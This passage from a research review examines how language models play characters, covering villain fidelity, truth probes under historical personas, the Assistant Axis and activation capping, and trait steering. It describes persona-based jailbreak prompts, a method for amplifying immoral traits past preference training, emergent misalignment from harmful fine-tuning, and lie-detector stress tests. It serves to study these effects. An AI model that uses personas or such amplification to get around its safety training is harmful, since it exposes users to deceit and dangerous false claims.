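A name alone works only because the model has already learned about the character, so one might expect models to play famous characters better than unknown ones. Jun, Choi and colleagues tested this in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026), first released in January 2026 as *Fame Fades, Nature Remains*.

The study used profiles of 109 famous characters, compiled from fan-written web pages about 34 films, dramas and animated works, and of another 102 characters invented by language models. All 211 profiles had the same 28 fields, covering topics such as personality, relationships, goals and morality, and most were about 600 words long. Five open-weight models then played the characters in two tests. In PersonaGym, the model answers single interview questions in character, and a judge scores each answer from 1 to 5.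 In the other test, three characters from the same work talk for 18 turns, and a judge deducts points for flaws.

Fame made almost no difference to the scores. In the interviews, famous characters led by 0.07 points at most. In the conversations, invented characters led by 1.7 to 4.5 points, but the difference was statistically reliable for only one of the five models. When the conversations were lengthened from 6 to 24 turns, the scores of famous characters declined, while those of invented characters held up and often improved.

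Jun and colleagues attribute this to the information available to the model. At the start, the model has the profile and whatever it learned in training, which for a famous character includes speech habits and past events. Some turns later, the conversation has given an invented character a history too, and the famous character has lost its advantage. What the model learned about the famous character may even make the portrayal worse, because the original plot doesn't fit the new scene.

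The researchers looked for this inside a model by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next one. They calculated the "attention lift" of each part of the text by dividing its share of attention by its share of the length, so 1 means no special emphasis. When Qwen3-8B played famous characters, the lift for the conversation history fell from 3.57 at 6 turns to 1.78 at 24, while the lift for the model's own output rose from 65 to 72. They interpret this as a shift from the conversation towards the model's own words and stored knowledge.

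That evidence is weak. For invented characters, the lift for the model's own output started lower, at 56, but rose by the same 7.4 points, so the rise can't explain why only the famous characters got worse. Attention to its own recent words is also different from reliance on what the model learned in training.

These tests don't show that House's influence wears off after a few messages. Every character in them came with a long profile, and Jun and colleagues warn that familiarity may matter more when the profile is sparse. A user who types "answer like Dr House" supplies no profile, so the model has only the name to work from. The scores also measure the quality of the role-play, so they would fall whether House's contempt faded over 24 turns or grew into a caricature.

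### Goals and values matter more than manner

The characters' morals made a much larger difference than their fame did. GPT-4o rated the moral values in each character's profile from 1 to 10, and the researchers classed characters rated 5 or below as immoral. All five models played immoral characters worse in both tests, by 0.20 to 0.35 points in the interviews and 5.9 to 9.2 in the conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 44.8 in conversations with at most one immoral character and 35.6 in those with two or three.

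Jun and colleagues then classified individual profile fields as moral or immoral, and tracked how scores changed as more of the three characters had an immoral entry in a given field. Scores stayed fairly stable for personality traits such as extraversion and fell most steeply for motivations, especially in the goals and morality fields.

This makes sense because a manner of speaking can go with almost any content, while a goal determines what the character does. A grumpy character, for example, can still give sound advice. The profile of James Moriarty, Sherlock Holmes's enemy, gives his goal as running a criminal empire across London, and elsewhere describes his exceptional emotional control. A model can show that control in any scene, but to pursue the goal it has to write threats and schemes, which its training as the Assistant works against.

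By the same reasoning, a model should portray House's bluntness easily, because it is a matter of manner, but portray his readiness to deceive patients less well, because that depends on his values. The autocratic chair in the surgical study by Bai and colleagues fits this pattern: a description of character alone made it quicker to operate but no less ready with a fallback. House is still a hard case for the theory. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that their division into moral and immoral may miss the complexity of anti-heroes.

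To check that morals caused the difference, the researchers rewrote the profiles. They kept each hero's personal details but replaced every other field with immoral content of the same length and style. Qwen3-235B's score in the conversations fell from 38.1 to 15.9. When immoral characters were rewritten as moral ones, its score for them rose from 29.7 to 33.1. Changing only a hero's goal lowered the score by 12 points.

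These drops are too large for morality alone to explain. A hero with a rewritten goal scored 26.0 and a fully rewritten hero scored 15.9, but characters who were immoral to begin with scored 29.7. The rewriting probably made some profiles inconsistent, with a villain's aims attached to a hero's life, and for famous heroes it also contradicted what the model had learned about them. Inconsistency can't be the whole explanation either, because giving an immoral character a decent goal should cause just as much of it, yet scores rose slightly in that case.

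### Does safety training remove the vices?

Yi and colleagues blame safety training for villains' low scores, but their benchmark compares finished models that differ in many other ways. The scores might be low because villains' profiles contain less information, because models are bad at role-play, or because the judges dislike villains.

Thin descriptions are the easiest of these explanations to dismiss. The profiles Jun and colleagues wrote averaged 570 words and 142 separate facts for immoral characters, and 609 words and 155 facts for moral ones. That difference looks too small to explain the gap, and the rewritten profiles kept their length. Moral RolePlay has no comparable check, so short or vague profiles could still explain some of the points its villains lost.

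The best evidence on training comes from OLMo 3.1, a model whose developers also released its intermediate versions. Jun and colleagues compared a version trained only to imitate sample answers with the next one, which had also gone through preference training, where developers adjust the model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely.

| Character fidelity in OLMo 3.1 | Moral | Immoral | Gap |
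|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.4 |
| After preference training | 16.7 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| After further training on checkable tasks | 15.2 | 7.6 | 7.7 |

Preference training nearly halved the model's fidelity to immoral characters and left its fidelity to moral ones about the same. Before that training, the gap between the two was small enough to be chance. Comparing the model before and after preference training gives much stronger evidence than ranking finished models, because the two versions share all their earlier training.

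This result comes from a single model family, however, and it doesn't show that rules about harm caused the difficulty with villains. Preference training favours pleasant, helpful answers in general, which could make villains blander even without a rule against deceit. Some of the difficulty was also there before preference training, when the judge rated the stories with immoral characters 5.8 points lower. The gap was almost the same afterwards, at 6.1. Jun and colleagues concede that scenes full of conflict and manipulation may simply be harder to write.

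They also found a way to test whether the models lack the skill. The researchers computed the model's scores for every possible next piece of text twice, once with the full profile and once with a cleaned profile from which they had removed the immoral fields, and combined them:

new score = full + α × (full − cleaned)

With α set to 1, anything that the immoral fields make more likely gets a second boost of the same size, without any change to the model itself. In Qwen3-8B, the fidelity of immoral characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4, slightly above the 13.9 that moral characters reached with the same method. In Mistral Small, it rose from 15.8 to 24.4. Both models can therefore play villains much better than they normally do, so weak acting skill can't be the main reason for their poor fidelity. Telling Qwen3-8B to stay in character helped far less.

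Playing villains more faithfully produced only slightly more harmful text. A separate safety model flagged 0.7 per cent of the lines that Qwen3-8B wrote for immoral characters with this method, compared with 0.3 per cent without it. Most of what ordinary generation leaves out is evidently not harmful in itself.

Bias in the judges is harder to rule out. One of PersonaGym's five criteria is toxicity control, so a convincing villain could lose marks for staying in character. Jun and colleagues reply that scores rose when they amplified the immoral fields, whereas a judge biased toward nice characters would have lowered them. This doesn't rule out a bias toward exaggeration, since the method makes a character's vices more conspicuous.

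Human raters also found this gap, though it was smaller in Mistral Small. They scored its conversations 3.63 out of 5 for moral characters and 3.39 for immoral ones, compared with 3.19 and 2.69 for a Qwen3 model. Amplifying the immoral fields raised the raters' score for Mistral Small's immoral characters by only 0.08, although it raised the judge's fidelity score by more than half. The two measures differ slightly because the raters also considered the quality of the dialogue. Only one person rated each sample. Still, the judge's score may overstate how much better the villains seem to a reader.

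## Playing Darwin: does a model come to believe what its character believes?

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled through an invisible medium called the luminiferous ether. No such medium exists, and a chatbot will normally say so if asked. But if a user tells it to answer as Charles Darwin, it may assert that the ether fills all of space. It could be performing the belief, which means it still treats the claim as false but writes it because Darwin would have made it. Or it could hold the belief in a working sense, which means it defends the claim, reasons from it and represents it internally the way it represents facts.

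The difference matters to someone who asks a model to answer as Dr House. Suppose the model, in character, calls a risky combination of drugs harmless. If it is only performing House's confidence, it still has the information that the combination is dangerous, and a follow-up question may bring that out. If House's name has changed what the model treats as true, the second answer will probably be wrong too.

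Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this mainly on historical figures, because the test needs claims that a character would clearly accept or reject. The beliefs of Darwin's time are on record, but Sturgeon and colleagues point out in a summary on LessWrong that nobody really knows what Voldemort takes to be true.

### Reading truth from a model's activity

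A truth probe is a simple classifier that estimates, from a model's internal activity, whether the model treats a statement as true. To build one, researchers give the model statements that they know to be true or false and record the activity that each produces as numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. They then fit a formula:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b so that true statements tend to score above zero and false ones below. Sturgeon and colleagues used 800 true and 800 false statements. "The Sun is larger than the Moon" scored about +2 on their main model, while some false claims that the historical figures would have accepted scored below −7.

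They fitted the probe before any role-play, then checked how the scores changed when the model took on a persona. For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each of several kinds. Four of these kinds, with examples for Darwin, are:

| | Darwin would have accepted it | Darwin would have rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The ether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
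| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between false claims Darwin would have believed, such as that the ether exists, and false claims he would have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. If playing Darwin made the model more credulous in general, scores for both kinds would rise. If it moved the model towards Darwin's own views, scores for the first kind should rise relative to the second.

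### Full adoption of the identity, little change in what looks true

The main analysis covered 15 personas. Ten were real people: Herodotus, Thucydides, the medieval scientist Ibn al-Haytham, Machiavelli, Ada Lovelace, Darwin, Marie Curie, Nikola Tesla, Alan Turing and Richard Nixon. The other five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer. Sturgeon and colleagues worked mainly with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the key tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B, both of which are far weaker than today's leading models.

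They brought out each persona in four ways. The two lightest were a system prompt and up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life that left out their name. The third was ordinary fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. The heaviest was Open Character Training, a longer procedure designed to instil a whole character.

With the system prompt, Llama answered in character every time it was asked for its name, birthplace, era and occupation. Its answers to broader questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, scored 59 out of 100 for how fully they expressed the character, compared with 87 after ordinary fine-tuning. When given 32 biographical facts that didn't name the person, the model took on the identity only half the time, usually for the more famous people and never for some of the obscure ones.

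To measure changes in belief, the researchers computed a "protection gap":

gap = change in score for accepted falsehoods − change in score for rejected falsehoods

In one set of readings, the system prompt lowered the scores of accepted falsehoods by 0.91 and those of rejected ones by 1.88, a gap of 0.97. The ether's score fell, so it had not started to look true, but it fell by less than the score for the Sun orbiting the Earth. Scores for simple facts that hold in any era fell by 2.38, so much of the movement came from something other than the character's beliefs.

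Those readings come from layer 30 of Llama's 80 layers, where the researchers later found that their probe could not separate true statements from false ones in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe ranked a true statement above a false one 92 per cent of the time, the system prompt still produced a gap of 0.86, and the gap was positive for all 15 personas. But the accepted falsehoods remained on the false side.

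It is less clear that the gap depends on the particular person. On Llama, biographical facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88, facts from other people's lives produced 0.67, and neutral encyclopaedia facts produced about 0.35. These figures would suggest that most of the effect is a general response to old-fashioned biography, but they are again layer 30 readings. On Qwen, where the probe worked well in chat format, only the right person's facts produced a positive gap. One set of neutral facts moved Qwen's gap to −2.24, further than the right biography moved it up (1.98), so irrelevant text in the prompt can also shift the readings a great deal.

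### How far fine-tuning moves a belief

To compare models trained differently, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled each model's scores so that 0 is its average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on 300 examples of Darwin's conversation raised the score for his false beliefs, such as the claim about the ether, by 0.05.

They compared this with emergent misalignment, which they produced by fine-tuning models on harmful medical advice. These models had no historical character to play, so the researchers tested them on other falsehoods, including Holocaust denial and praise for Stalin. On Llama, such "historical-evil" claims rose by 0.28.

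The contrast is real but smaller than it looks from those two numbers. The 0.28 is the average rise for the two subjects, out of 13, that moved most. The average across all 13, which include harmless controls, was about 0.11. The two experiments also used different statements, and a model's belief about the ether may be harder to shift than its belief about a dictator.

Open Character Training came in between. On Llama, it raised the probe readings for accepted falsehoods by 0.20 more than those for rejected ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning showed no such difference when the researchers fitted a new probe to each trained model. It also made modern truths that the character's era rejected look less true. Both shifts were smaller on Qwen. In a separate test, the trained models denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. This much character training changes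 more than what the model says, but a user who types a name into a chat gives the model no comparable training.

### "Are you sure? Many experts disagree"

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested the models' commitment without probes. They put a false claim into the model's own earlier turn, challenged it with the words above, and had a judge model decide whether the next answer defended the claim. In a second test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned as if the claim were true.

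After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama defended its character's false beliefs 14 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 35 per cent of the time. For Qwen the figures were 17 and 26 per cent. Defence was even rarer with lighter methods. Llama still defended claims that were both true and acceptable to the character 65 per cent of the time, so it was not giving up every claim when challenged. It defended falsehoods that the character would have rejected 0.5 per cent of the time.

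The fine-tuned Darwin often backed down while staying in character. When challenged about the ether, it replied, "I confess I am no physicist", and added that it should not have spoken with such certainty.

Models with emergent misalignment defended their false claims far more often, 56 per cent of the time on Llama and 43 per cent on Qwen. The amount of training could have explained the difference, since 300 examples is few. The researchers therefore trained Llama on 7,049 examples of Ada Lovelace's conversation, the same number as in the medical-advice set, with the same settings.

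| Llama after 7,049 examples | Ada Lovelace | Harmful medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of false claims towards true | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Defends the claim | 3% | 46% |
| Reasons from the claim | 26% | 91% |

More training in character moved the probe's reading further but did not make the model stand by its claims. Training on the full medical-advice set gave 0.44 here and 0.28 in the main analysis, so small differences on this scale mean little.

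Defending a claim is also an imperfect sign of believing it, because the challenge partly measures stubbornness. Open Character Training made Llama defend the character's false beliefs 62 per cent of the time, slightly more than emergent misalignment did, although the probe showed a smaller shift than it did for emergent misalignment. Models with emergent misalignment also defended false statements on neutral subjects at high rates, a category that includes "Paris is the capital of Germany", but on Llama the probe showed almost no rise for those statements.

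Within the historical personas, the two kinds of evidence agree to some extent. Claims that scored one standard deviation above average on the probe survived a challenge about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for those one standard deviation below. The correlation is weak (0.21), but it held for 14 of the 15 personas.

### What the probe may measure instead of belief

A probe finds whatever separates its true examples from its false ones. True sentences are usually more likely to appear in text, and a model trained to be honest is usually following its instructions when it writes them. A probe could track likelihood or instruction-following instead of truth and still pass an ordinary test.

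von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests that separate them. In one, the model must put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The researchers then compare "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. They tried eight existing probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Seven usually rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful, and the eighth only escaped because it tended to read backwards in general.

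Another test describes a character called Nora who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, and leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her. One of the eight probes was trained on plain factual statements, much like the one in the Darwin study. On Llama, it ranked true answers above Nora's false ones 62 per cent of the time, not far from chance. On Gemma 4 31B, a model from Google, it ranked Nora's answer higher almost every time, so there it was reading what the character believed.

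These flaws don't transfer directly to the Darwin results. Von Klinski and colleagues read that probe at layer 18 of Llama, while Sturgeon and colleagues had found that theirs worked in chat format only at much deeper layers. When a model plays Darwin, it is also more likely to make the claim about the ether, and the claim fits its instructions better. A probe that tracked likelihood or obedience would therefore probably exaggerate the change in belief, yet Sturgeon and colleagues found little change. The flaws could, however, explain away the small protection gap.

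There is some evidence against that as well. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate claims Darwin would accept from claims he would reject, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's. The truth probe was therefore not just detecting what Darwin would say. But a single probe could still miss a real change. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a hypothesis that models represent truth along several directions, some general and some specific to a subject. If so, a shift confined to Victorian physics might hardly show on a probe trained on ordinary facts.

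A bigger difficulty is that even a large shift in the readings need not be a change of belief. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3 27B. In one, the model's scripted lines promoted the spiritual power of chakras and ended with the model calling itself a god. By then the readings for questions about chakras had flipped, so that false answers registered as factual and true ones as not factual. Readings for general science barely changed.

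In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe readings switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play, since a real change of mind probably wouldn't reverse with every turn. The same shift in readings could therefore support either role-play or a real change of mind, depending on how long it lasts and what else changes with it.

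Their work also limits how far the Darwin result applies to long chats. The readings hardly changed after the model had written an openly fictional story about a civilisation inside the Sun. A conversation with House is like that story in that it starts as an open pretence, but it is also like the chakra script, because the model keeps speaking as House turn after turn. Sturgeon and colleagues scored single statements and brief exchanges, not long chats. The flips were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion one, so larger models than these might shift more.

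### Fictional characters

Sturgeon and colleagues included ten fictional characters as controls: Sherlock Holmes, Gandalf, Saruman, the Doctor from *Doctor Who*, Ripley from *Alien*, Deckard from *Blade Runner*, and the machines HAL 9000, GLaDOS, Marvin and C-3PO. For these characters, an accepted falsehood was a claim that is true in the character's world, such as "The Force binds the galaxy together" for C-3PO.

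The main analysis leaves out these characters, and the appendix gives no separate protection gaps or defence rates for them. They appear only in a check that pools all 30 personas, including five living or recent people. For each persona, the researchers fitted a new truth probe to the fine-tuned model. The new probes pointed in nearly the same direction as the original (a similarity of 0.97, where 1 is identical) and separated true from false statements about 96 per cent of the time. Training a model to talk like Gandalf therefore left its general way of representing truth almost intact, but this doesn't show whether the model came to treat any particular claim about Middle-earth as true.

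The stress test by von Klinski and colleagues provides more direct evidence, though its fictional characters are unnamed. They include a wizard from the world of Harry Potter, a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Other personas include flat-earthers and medieval physicians. The researchers designed a new probe that avoids the known flaws, partly by training it on cases where the instructions call for a wrong answer. Across all 15 personas, the probe ranked Llama's true answers above its in-character falsehoods about 98 per cent of the time. The model could deny basic facts in role and still represent them much as the Assistant does.

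The wizard and the Federation citizen scored lowest, at 89 per cent, when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt. A fictional persona had the lowest score on all three models in the study. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that books and fan sites describe these fictional worlds so fully and consistently that the model's facts about them become entangled with its facts about the real world.

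The problem may be smaller for House, because he lives in something close to our own world. But most of the beliefs that make him House aren't checkable facts. "Everybody lies" is an attitude to people, and a probe trained on geography and simple science is poorly suited to detecting whether a model has adopted it. The Darwin study is therefore better evidence about whether a model comes to believe House's medical claims than about whether it comes to share his morals.

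It is also unclear how much of the result comes from a name alone. In the main text, Sturgeon and colleagues describe their system prompt as a minimal "You are [Name]", but an appendix describes a longer one that also specifies the person's era, style of speech and limits of knowledge.

### Why a performance can still do harm

Von Klinski and colleagues count an in-character falsehood as a lie if it contradicts what the Assistant would normally say, even when it fits the character perfectly. Many philosophers would call this acting. The researchers count it as a lie for a practical reason, because the user reads the same false statement whatever the model's reason for producing it. Someone who takes the drugs that House called harmless is in the same danger whether or not the model represented the claim as false.

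A false premise that a character adopts for effect can also end up in the model's later advice. Llama models fine-tuned to play historical characters reasoned from the characters' false beliefs in about a third of their follow-up answers. Sturgeon and colleagues call this close to the rate for unmodified models, but in the misalignment tests the unmodified models did so at most 13 per cent of the time on any subject.

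Asking "Are you sure?" helps separate a character's false claims from its true ones, but not reliably. Llama in character failed to defend 86 per cent of its character's false beliefs and 35 per cent of the true claims. If half of a character's claims were false, a claim Llama failed to defend would have a 71 per cent chance of being false, and one it defended would still have an 18 per cent chance.

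Asking the question again in a new chat, without the character's name, is a better check. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the models answered correctly as the Assistant, and the same models got all of them wrong in character. Removing the persona won't help with a question that the Assistant would also get wrong.

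## Which traits lie close together inside a model, and can one be turned up alone?

The internal activity that researchers probe for truth also differs with the character a model plays. If playing a gruff doctor produces much the same activity as playing a liar or a rule-breaker, a request for gruffness might also bring dishonesty and rule-breaking. Researchers can map which roles and traits lie close together, and they can push a model towards a single trait to see what else changes.

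### A map of 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues made such a map for *The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026. They used three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and 275 roles, all of them types rather than named characters, from editor and lawyer to jester, ghost and hive. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, for a total of 1,200 answers. For example, the models were asked how they view people who take credit for others' work, a question that a diplomatic character and an acerbic one would answer differently. A model judge then picked out the answers in which the model had really taken on the role.

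The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over each role's answers. This gave each role a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They then used principal component analysis to find the main ways the points differ. This technique finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the most spread-out direction at right angles to that one, and so on. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 of these directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among roles.

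The largest axis was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. It ran from evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end to bards, ghosts, tricksters and other theatrical characters at the other. The default Assistant was only 3 per cent of the range away from the consultants' end, but nearer the middle on the other main axes. The researchers therefore read the largest axis as a measure of how much a character resembles the Assistant. They defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activity minus the average activity of the roles.

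Most of this structure seems to form before the model is trained to be the Assistant. When the researchers ran the same answers through a version of Gemma that had only been pre-trained, they found nearly identical axes. This fits the persona selection model, in which an LLM learns characters during pre-training and post-training selects among them.

A second map, of 240 traits, had a similar main axis, which ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. In Llama, the five traits least like the default Assistant were edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic and flippant. House has most of these traits, so his manner would take Llama far from its default even without his ethics.

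The axis also helps answer whether a model given a character's name is still the Assistant doing an impression or whether the character has replaced the Assistant. When the researchers asked Qwen, playing an economist, where it came from, it said a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. After they pushed its activity away from the Assistant end of the axis, it said it was born in São Paulo. A stronger push produced mystical, rambling prose. Impression and replacement therefore seem to lie on a continuous range, and the same prompt can lead to either.

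### Spies and saboteurs at the blunt end

The smaller axes differed more between models. The researchers labelled them by looking at the roles at each end, and put question marks after their labels for the third-largest axis.

| Model | Roles at one end | Roles at the other end | Tentative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | Caregiver, counselor, empath, idealist, healer | Hacker, spy, saboteur, smuggler, robot | Empathetic to blunt |
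| Llama 3.3 70B | Idealist, survivor, blogger, evangelist, altruist | Robot, mathematician, virus, examiner, void | Passionate to robotic |
| Gemma 2 27B | Archaeologist, collector, composer, philosopher, naturalist | Teacher, tutor, instructor, teenager, assistant | Solitary to relational |

Four of the five roles at Qwen's blunt end work by deceiving people or breaking rules. If a request for bluntness moves Qwen's activity in that direction, the activity also moves towards characters who deceive people or break rules. Naming a character like House, who is blunt, deceives people and breaks rules, might move it further.

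The label may be wrong, though. Spies and smugglers are secretive, so "caring to cold" would describe the same roles at least as well, and would explain the robot better. The axis may also be specific to Qwen. Llama's version matched Qwen's only moderately (0.56), and Gemma's was almost unrelated.

Even a correct label wouldn't prove carry-over, because two characters can share a position on one axis and differ on all the others. Angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing a demon. A frank editor and a saboteur could likewise be equally blunt. Together, all the role axes explained only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activity during ordinary chats.

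The researchers did not push Qwen along this axis and check whether its answers became more contemptuous or deceitful. Until somebody runs that experiment, the map is a good source of guesses about which traits to score when testing House.

### Holding a model near its default

The researchers did intervene on the largest axis. They developed a method called activation capping, which leaves the model alone while its activity is close enough to the Assistant and corrects it when it strays too far:

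h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, h·v is how far the activity lies towards the Assistant end, and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 10. If h·v is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If h·v is 4, the minimum is −6, so the formula adds 6 units of v, which raises h·v to 10.

They set τ close to the Assistant's typical value and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They then tried 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful request with a persona likely to comply. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent. It didn't lower overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

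Without the cap, such prompts succeeded at least 65 per cent of the time, so about a quarter would still work after a 60 per cent cut. The researchers also chose this setting because it did best on these same tests, so the result probably overstates the cap's effect a little.

One conversation suggests that capping can let a model play a role without adopting the role's ethics. A user told Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trading. With the cap on, Qwen still accepted the role, but it refused the unethical requests or redirected the user to legal alternatives. Someone who names House for his bluntness similarly wants the bluntness without the dishonesty. But the researchers didn't measure how much of a character's manner survives capping. Since sarcasm and irreverence lie so far from the default, a capped House might be less sarcastic as well as less dishonest. The method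 also requires access to the model's internals, which ChatGPT users don't have.

Users without such access can still move a model somewhat through the kinds of questions they ask. In the same conversation with the cap off, questions about the broker's background moved Qwen further from the Assistant, and practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back. After enough practical questions, Qwen refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had answered every earlier unethical question. Across many simulated chats, requests to write in a particular voice moved models away from the Assistant, while requests for editing or how-to advice kept them close. Asking a model to review a business plan as House combines a request for a voice with a request for practical help.

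### Adding a single trait

The Assistant Axis measures a whole character. To change one trait, researchers use the trait directions that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 under the name persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the procedure needs nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into the contrasting prompts, and the direction is the difference between two averages:

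v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Steering adds a multiple of this direction:

h ← h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the push. Researchers can also measure how far the model's activity lies along the same direction without changing anything. None of the studies described here used this measurement to compare "be blunt" with "answer like Dr House", but it would show whether the name moves the model further towards contempt or deceit.

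Two directions can overlap. Researchers usually measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposites. In a model with only two dimensions, bluntness might be the direction b = (1, 0) and contempt the direction c = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Adding 5 units of b moves the model 5 units towards bluntness and 5 × 0.6 = 3 units towards contempt.

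One remedy is to subtract the shared part from the bluntness direction:

b′ = b − 0.6c = (0.64, −0.48)

This new direction is at right angles to contempt, because 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0, but it has less effect on bluntness. Adding 5 units of b′ increases bluntness by 5 × 0.64 = 3.2. To regain the full 5 units, the researchers would have to multiply b′ by about 7.8, which moves the activity 25 per cent further than the original push did. Strong pushes eventually turn a model's output into nonsense, which limits how much they can compensate this way. If the similarity between bluntness and contempt were 0.87, the corrected direction would keep only about a quarter of the original's effect on bluntness.

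### From overlapping directions to overlapping behaviour

Trait directions overlap in real models. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted ten directions from Qwen2.5-7B, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions that psychologists commonly use. The directions for calm and dependable had a similarity of 0.75, those for outgoing and careless 0.64, and those for nervous and careless 0.60. The researchers attribute these overlaps to stereotypes in the text the model learned from, such as the idea that outgoing people neglect details.

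They then pushed the model towards nervousness alone and had a model judge score its answers for both nervousness and carelessness.

| Strength of the push (α) | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

At full strength, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, or 18 per cent as much. Feng and colleagues conclude that steering is specific to the intended trait despite the overlap. Carelessness did rise much less than a similarity of 0.60 might suggest, probably because only a fairly large shift in activity changes what the model writes.

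That conclusion is a little generous, however, because carelessness started near zero and rose more than sixfold. On the logit scale that Hunter and colleagues use to correct for low starting levels, carelessness moved more than a third as far as nervousness. A user who wanted a nervous character might accept that, but someone who wanted a blunt doctor might not accept a sixfold rise in deception, even from a very low level.

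The side effects were at least predictable in this case. Pushing towards inventiveness alone added 0.7 points of carelessness, and a moderate push towards nervousness added 7.7. When the researchers did both at once, carelessness rose by exactly the sum, 8.4 points. Other pairs barely interacted. With the push towards outgoingness held constant, changing the push towards compassion moved the extraversion score by no more than 1.2 points. One matching sum is weak evidence that side effects generally add up, but if they do, a developer could measure each trait's side effects once and use them to estimate those of a combination.

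*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a more general measure, the average change in the other traits per unit of change in the target trait. In its tests, trait scores usually changed roughly linearly as the push grew stronger. If bluntness and contempt both behave that way, a gentler push would add less contempt but also proportionally less bluntness.

Researchers create some of the overlap between traits when they define them. Feng and colleagues describe their "self-interested" trait as competitive, sceptical and direct, with straightforward communication. A direction built from that description includes both selfishness and directness, so it can't show whether the model links them. The trait was also hard to induce. At full strength its score rose only from 7.7 to 20.8, which the researchers attribute to safety training. But the same method gave Llama 3 8B an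 antagonism score of 4.75 out of 5 on another test, so the difficulty may be specific to one model or one way of scoring.

### When two traits are pushed together

House is sarcastic, impolite, clever and conscientious about a diagnosis all at once. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested whether steering can combine traits by pushing Qwen3-8B towards every possible pair of 19 general traits.

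| Result | Pairs | Average similarity of the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Both traits came through | 64 | 0.13 |
| One trait dominated | 67 | −0.02 |
| Both traits weakened | 40 | 0.24 |

Pairs in which both traits weakened had the most similar directions on average. Two pushes in nearly the same direction can add up to one that is too strong, so similar traits don't necessarily reinforce each other. But average similarity differs little between outcomes, and Zeng and colleagues call cosine similarity "useful but insufficient" for predicting the result.

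Whether the model already showed a trait by default was more informative. All 40 failures came from pairs in which the model showed neither trait strongly without steering. Many involved anger, impoliteness or sarcasm, so building House by combining separate trait directions might not work. When one of the two traits was already a default, such as conscientiousness, the pair never failed completely. Both traits appeared in 26 of those 48 pairs, and one dominated in the other 22, where at worst the default trait suppressed the added one.

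That is mildly encouraging for someone who wants a blunt but conscientious assistant, since the likely failure is too little bluntness. But the researchers always used the maximum strength for both traits, and lower strengths might combine better. They also didn't test random directions of the same size, so some of the failures may come from disturbing the model too much, regardless of the traits. Their "impolite" trait combines bluntness with irritation and unnecessary harshness, so it doesn't test bluntness alone.

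### Forcing the directions apart

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, studied a pair of traits close to what a user has in mind when asking a model to play House. They wanted a therapy chatbot that would be warm towards patients without simply agreeing with them. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, overlaps with warmth in the model's activity, so the researchers converted the activity into coordinates that gave each trait its own axis, adjusted the values there and converted them back. They tested Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, on questions with two possible answers.

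| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
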